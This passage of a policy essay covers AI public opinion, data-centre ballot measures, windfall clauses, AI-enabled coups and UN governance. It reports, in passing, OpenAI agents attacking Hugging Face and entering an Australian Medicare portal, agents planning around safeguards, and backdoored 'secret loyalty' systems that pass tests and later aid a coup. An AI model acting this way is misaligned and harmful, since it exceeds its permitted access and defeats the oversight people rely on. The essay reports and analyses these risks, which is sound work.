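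In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026).

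When pollsters ask about several dangers from AI, more people worry about the familiar ones than about extinction, though the share who worry about extinction is still remarkable. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of American adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction.

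These polls also give some idea of how partisan the issue has become.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the pause and superintelligence ban (Data for Progress) | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
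| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| High risk of more economic inequality (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The partisan gap is smallest on the strictest policy and largest on inequality, where the parties already disagreed. AP-NORC also found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. This could change quickly if one party makes AI its cause. American opinion on climate change was much less partisan in the early 1990s than it is now.

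### What voters rejected in November

In the November elections, local ballot measures related to AI were mainly about data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. Other counts go as high as 47 but also include only one defeat for limits, in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

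The size of these victories supports Hibbard's claim that lobbyists lose when the public cares. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that 77% of voters rejected data centres. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. But voters decided these measures directly, and legislators may be easier to lobby.

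In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half. These findings may not be independent, because one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

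The 56% figure is less impressive beside the other answers. Voters could name many major factors, and CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten named government corruption and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

The question also combined AI with data centres, so the results cannot show whether voters feared rogue machines or higher electricity bills. Most of the other evidence points to bills. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, whose poll found 55% of Ohio adults against data centres in their communities, describes worries across the state about household electricity bills and the power grid in FOX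 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Many of the measures cap a site's power use, typically at 25 megawatts. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Opposition to data centres also began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes a November 2025 election for the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia. The winner, Peter Hubbard, said voters cared most about affordability, closely followed by data centres and their use of water, power and land. Local opponents had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June that year.

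Fear of AI itself probably played some part. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres near them, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. In the ABC poll, about two thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. An AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if it ran in another state, so the extra opposition must come from local concerns.

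Limits on new data centres would be a poorly targeted way to prevent an intelligence explosion. A software-driven explosion could run on chips that companies already have, and a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to automated AI research and video streaming. National Law Review adds that the limits may make existing sites more valuable, which would help the companies that own them. The limits resemble the crude bans that Fist and colleagues feared, but they may be a sensible way for voters to protect their water or keep their bills down.

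### What Congress has done since

The new Congress does not meet until January, and the outgoing one has mostly prepared for it. Lau and colleagues report promises of investigations and further work on bills, but no new law on automated research. The new AI safety caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, drawing on contacts in industry and intelligence agencies.

Democrats have not agreed on who should handle the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Much of the attention in November went to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal and got his job back 11 days later, after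 Trump lobbied the board.

Events may influence legislators more than opinion polls do. According to WLRN, members of both parties proposed AI bills after the Hugging Face attack, months before the election. Humans in Control (2026), a grassroots group that wants a verifiable international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI, hopes to make safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 election. That could be very late if Paul Christiano is right about the next three years.

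### Citizens' assemblies

An opinion poll records what people think before they have studied a subject. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, hear from experts on different sides and then make recommendations. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI in this way, though their conclusions were not binding.

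In 1976 alarm about genetic research led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to temporarily halt certain experiments in which Harvard scientists planned to combine genes from different organisms. The council appointed a board of non-specialist residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. In early 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made this law. Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology. Some of November's data-centre measures last only 180 days, which would give a town time to study the issue and set rules in the same way.

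Deliberation is slow, however. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum that followed its recommendations came 18 months later. The tenfold speed-up takes about as long if r is 1.4. An assembly on automated research would have to meet well before full automation, and it would need facts that companies now keep private.

### Facts the public would need

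The polls and elections show that Americans are aware of AI's dangers, but they show much less about how well people understand them. Someone may know that AI could escape human control and still be unable to tell whether a bill would prevent that. To judge that, voters would need to know what work companies have automated, who supervises it and what has gone wrong, though they would not need to follow the mathematics.

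The public could be misled if it knew only how much AI research is automated and not how much of it people check. Suppose AI systems do 60% of the research at one company, where people check 90% of important changes, and 30% at another, where people check 10%. If a newspaper published only the automation figures, the first company would look more alarming, although the second has much weaker supervision.

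Incident counts also need context, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. A useful report would explain what the AI system did, whether the company or a victim noticed first, how long it took to notice, and whether anyone outside the company had checked the fix. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, but it was worse than the count alone would show because one of the victims noticed it before OpenAI did.

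In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find that no law requires disclosure of the vast majority of this information. The FRONTIER Act's reports on internal use would go to the Commerce Department in confidence, which could help officials but not voters. Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, with an exception for some new breakthroughs. They think leading companies already know most of the industry's general technical trends, so publishing those would give competitors little.

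Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, goes further and argues that the public has a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. He concedes that this could teach bad actors how to build dangerous AI, and proposes that governments respond by searching for and analysing all powerful systems. However, voters could judge how well a company supervises its AI without knowing its training methods, and publishing those methods would mainly help its rivals.

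## How people outside the leading companies and states could be protected

An intelligence explosion that began in California would affect a nurse in Nairobi, but unlike American voters, she cannot help elect a Congress that might regulate AI companies. The leading frontier developers are all in the United States or China, and a small number of executives and officials there will decide how fast to automate AI research. People elsewhere have already felt some effects of this AI development. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a portal of statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

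### Three interests that can conflict

People outside the leading companies and states want to be safe, to share in the benefits of AI, and not to be dominated by whoever controls the most powerful systems. A policy that serves one of these interests can damage another. If a single heavily guarded laboratory did all the advanced research, it would have no rival to race against and could take more care, but nobody could stand up to the people who ran it. If models were released freely, anyone with enough hardware could use them without permission, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to help terrorists make a virus. A company could also share the benefits by paying everyone on Earth a generous income, but still dominate people by threatening to cut off its critics.

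Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", which leaves most people and countries much weaker than the few that control it. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he considers open-source models an important remedy. Hugging Face hosts such models, so he has a commercial interest in them. But the company also used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, which is a fair argument for not leaving the best tools to a few owners.

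### Sharing the profits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought companies could still profit under this principle. He suggested that a company could promise to share only what it earned above some very large sum, such as a trillion dollars a year.

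*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned this suggestion into a draft commitment. A company would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre behind the proposal, used 1% of the world's total output as a rough threshold for a windfall. The donation rates work like income tax brackets, except that the brackets grow with the world economy. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.9% of that year's world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

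| Part of the company's profit | Share of world output | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $268 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| $2.68 trillion to $5 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | | | $488.12 billion |

This company's profit is below 10% of world output, the level above which a 50% rate would apply, so it gives away just under a tenth of its profit. That is about $49 a year for each of ten billion people, which would not replace anyone's wages. If the money went only to the poorest 800 million, each would get about $610 a year, which would matter a great deal to someone living on two or three dollars a day. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, notes that even the most profitable company today is several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% threshold. The institute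 has been studying a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" in which everyone born on Earth would own a share.

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why a company should share a windfall, including protection for people who lose their jobs and less risk of political upheaval. They also note that humanity as a whole will have borne the risks of developing the technology. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that generative AI draws its value from training data that people took centuries to produce. If either of these last two arguments is right, sharing the windfall is closer to repaying a debt than to giving to charity.

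The promise was attractive in practice mainly because it cost little when a windfall was unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the cost of the promise at $649 million, though a rate of exactly 10% gives roughly $1 billion. American courts usually let directors make donations that could plausibly benefit the company, and judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. A promise with a small expected cost should pass that test. But if a company today had a 10% chance of owing the same annual sum from 2036, the promise would cost it around $200 billion. Few boards could easily justify that, so it may already be too late for companies to sign cheaply.

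A company can also withdraw a promise to share its profits before it pays anything. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with a stake of about a quarter. To prevent this, a windfall clause would need to be a contract that outsiders could enforce. Even then, a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might spend all its income on chips and report no profit, so it could become extraordinarily powerful without owing anything under the clause.

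O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, since elected governments would decide how to spend the revenue. But an American tax would mostly benefit Americans, while a windfall clause could send money abroad. They don't say who would distribute that money.

Sharing might also make companies more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to a model of companies racing to build AI and found that they rarely wanted to withdraw their support, even after learning one another's capabilities. In the earlier race model, when companies A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each saw the other's success as a disaster, A chose a safety level of 0.3. By that model's formula, if sharing halved their enmity, A would choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. But the clause pays humanity rather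 than the losing company's shareholders, so it might reduce enmity much less than this.

### How a small group could seize power

Money would not protect people from whoever controlled the AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers and commanders were slow to carry out their orders, and enough legislators got into parliament to vote it down within hours.

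Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- A head of government or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

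An intelligence explosion would make exclusive access more dangerous, because a project that was slightly ahead could soon be far ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar danger between countries. Suppose two economies follow the same path of accelerating growth, one a year behind the other. The leader's economy is 3% larger when growth is 3% a year, but twice as large when growth reaches 100% a year. The leader could also use its temporary advantage to claim minerals, energy sites or resources in space before anyone else could reach them.

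The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are mostly meant to keep any one person from controlling too much. Developers would write rules against using their systems to seize power, enforce those rules on their own executives, search models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. For example, if an army's drones ran on three companies' software, it would be harder for one company to turn the army against the state.

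Governments would also need limits on their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, much as soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders. They also want governments to publish information about these systems, such as specifications of how the models should behave, and to buy AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. A legislature could use such a tool to review thousands of executive decisions that its staff wouldn't have time to read. Citizens and civil society groups would need timely access to capable AI too, to detect and contest abuses.

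It is hard to build a machine that follows the law, because people disagree about what the law is in the first hours of a constitutional crisis, and a president can usually find a lawyer who approves of the plan. A system that refused every disputed order might fail during a real invasion, while one that obeyed until a court ruled might obey for too long. Requiring several officials from different branches to approve certain orders would mean the system didn't have to determine whether those orders were legal. This would be slower, but the delay is probably worth accepting for orders to use force inside the country.

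Secret loyalties are the hardest problem for an outsider, since nobody can tell what a model intends from its weights. An auditor might have to inspect how the developer trained the model and who could interfere with the training. This is another reason to want auditors inside the companies, and it applies even if the AI isn't misaligned, because a perfectly obedient system would be ideal for a coup.

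### Which preparations can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligence could solve some of these problems, so it might be reasonable to leave those for it. But others will arrive before AI systems that are both able to help and safe to trust, and some solutions will no longer be available by then.

Designing a vaccine against a weapon that nobody has invented can wait for better AI, but building the factory to make it probably can't, because construction would speed up much less than research. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, which also takes years. People could use AI's advice later when writing new rules about the rights of digital beings or property in space, but MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to start designing the institutions now.

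Agreements to share power have the firmest deadline, because they are easiest to reach while no one knows who will win. Suppose two states are equally likely to emerge from an intelligence explosion dominant. Each might prefer a guaranteed half of the gains, with a veto over major decisions, to a 50% chance of getting everything. If one of them later becomes 95% certain of winning, it has little reason to accept the same deal. Limits on government AI within a country are also easier to agree on early, since politicians are more willing to restrain an office when they don't know who will hold it.

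People also cannot make decisions ten times faster just because research speeds up tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real discussions, thought the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

The drawback of early agreements is that people would write them with little idea of what they were regulating. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that AI could enforce a regime's rules indefinitely, and that the constitution of a world government might last an extremely long time. An early power-sharing treaty should therefore settle who gets a say, leave most other questions open, and set dates for its own review.

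### The United Nations and the American refusal

I. J. Good hoped that a single ultraintelligent machine would end up under United Nations control, but the UN's actual role is much smaller. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva for all UN members. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's central worry is that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

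The panel followed this in September with a brief on the Hugging Face attack. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding AI was "unravelling" because agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them. However, the panel cannot make a company hand over its records. Its members also differ in emphasis. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), Joelle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, says that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wants to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree.

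A panel like this needs to keep its scientists free from political pressure while ensuring that governments accept its findings. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose their authority when they fail to do both. For countries without frontier developers, the panel may be the only source of expert advice that doesn't come from a company or a rival government.

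The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and make decisions that bind every UN member. On 23 September it heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Delangue and Bengio. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would add little unless it also required developers to build safeguards and let someone test them.

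RMF24 reports that the meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to hold AI back with new global structures. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. China risks little by calling for these while the United States refuses, so the statement is weak evidence of what China would accept from inspectors. Either country could veto a binding resolution.

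Two days before the Council met, 22 leaders asked for something more ambitious in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They come from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission also signed. They want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not ask for a slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. But he told Politico that he wanted to leave this open so nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *AI*.

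Under other proposals, countries would build advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes one secure international laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it may do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assess the evidence and advise | A right to see company records |
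| Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discuss policy | Power to decide anything |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them with vetoes | Impose sanctions and binding decisions | Agreement among the five |
| Inspectorate (proposed) | Probably a board of states, with professional inspectors | Check sites and report violations | A treaty and American consent |
| Joint laboratory (proposed) | The states that join | Develop advanced AI and share it | Rivals able to restrain it, and a leading state willing to join |

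The IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own sites it may inspect. An AI inspectorate would instead have to start with the two strongest countries, which makes the IAEA an awkward model in this respect. A joint laboratory would reduce racing and could share its results widely, but if it succeeded it would hold more power than any company does now. Its members would need to divide control of the models and data centres so that no host government could seize everything at once.

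### What other countries can do alone

Countries that want an inspectorate could found one without the United States, but it might achieve little. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, for example, came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Other governments have more influence when they control something AI companies need, such as customers or machinery.

The European Union controls access to about 450 million customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion. By comparison, a year of fines at $1 million a day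 under the FRONTIER Act would total $365 million.

These powers are strongest over models that companies sell in Europe, so they might not reach a research model used only inside the company that developed it. Companies can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. If others did the same with their best systems, Europeans would lose the benefits and still face the risks. The US government might also retaliate, since Trump threatened in 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

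Supply chains may offer more leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory they use. Together, these countries could refuse to supply developers that did not admit inspectors.

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment would have to use their leverage early. If a developer doubles its stock of chips every year, a one-year embargo would leave it with half the chips it had planned. But it could keep using the chips it already had, and a software-driven explosion might not require any more. The supplier countries also depend on the United States. Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The Dutch government has kept ASML's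 most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American request. So far this leverage has mostly served the United States, and supplier governments would need much more courage to use it against the United States.

Middle powers could gain some protection with less confrontation by agreeing on one set of tests and one incident report form, so that a company faced a single demand from a large market instead of twenty from small ones. They could also share the cost of an evaluation body and of data centres where their own researchers and hospitals could run capable models, so that no foreign company could cut off their access overnight. Even Kratsios's advice to build national expertise would support some of this. These countries could start at the G20 in 2027, when Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency. None of this would stop an intelligence explosion in California,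 but it would give these countries their own evidence and some bargaining power.

### Whether delay would hurt the poorest most

Anyone who slows AI to protect the world's poor has to consider what the poor would lose from the delay. Malaria, which AI might help fight, kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If AI would raise a poor country's growth from 4% to 8% a year, a two-year delay would also leave its people about 7% poorer in every later year, for as long as the faster growth lasted. Europeans and Americans who can comfortably wait for better AI should be careful about making that decision for them.

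Inventions don't reach everyone at once. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in 1996, but in 2003 only about 100,000 of the millions of people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. Price and politics caused most of the delay. The gains from faster growth might also go mainly to the owners of chips, while AI takes over the call-centre and office work that some poorer countries now sell abroad. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa evidently thought their people could have both oversight and access, since they signed the September call, which asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

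Most of the protections in question, such as a windfall clause, limits on automated armies and a second supplier for government AI, would not slow medical research. A long halt would delay cures, and its supporters should have an answer for the poorest people who would miss them. Part of that answer could be to direct more of the existing AI at diseases that companies neglect because the patients have no money. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which governments promise to buy a medicine before anyone has developed it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children, and manufacturers have since supplied the vaccines to dozens of poor countries.
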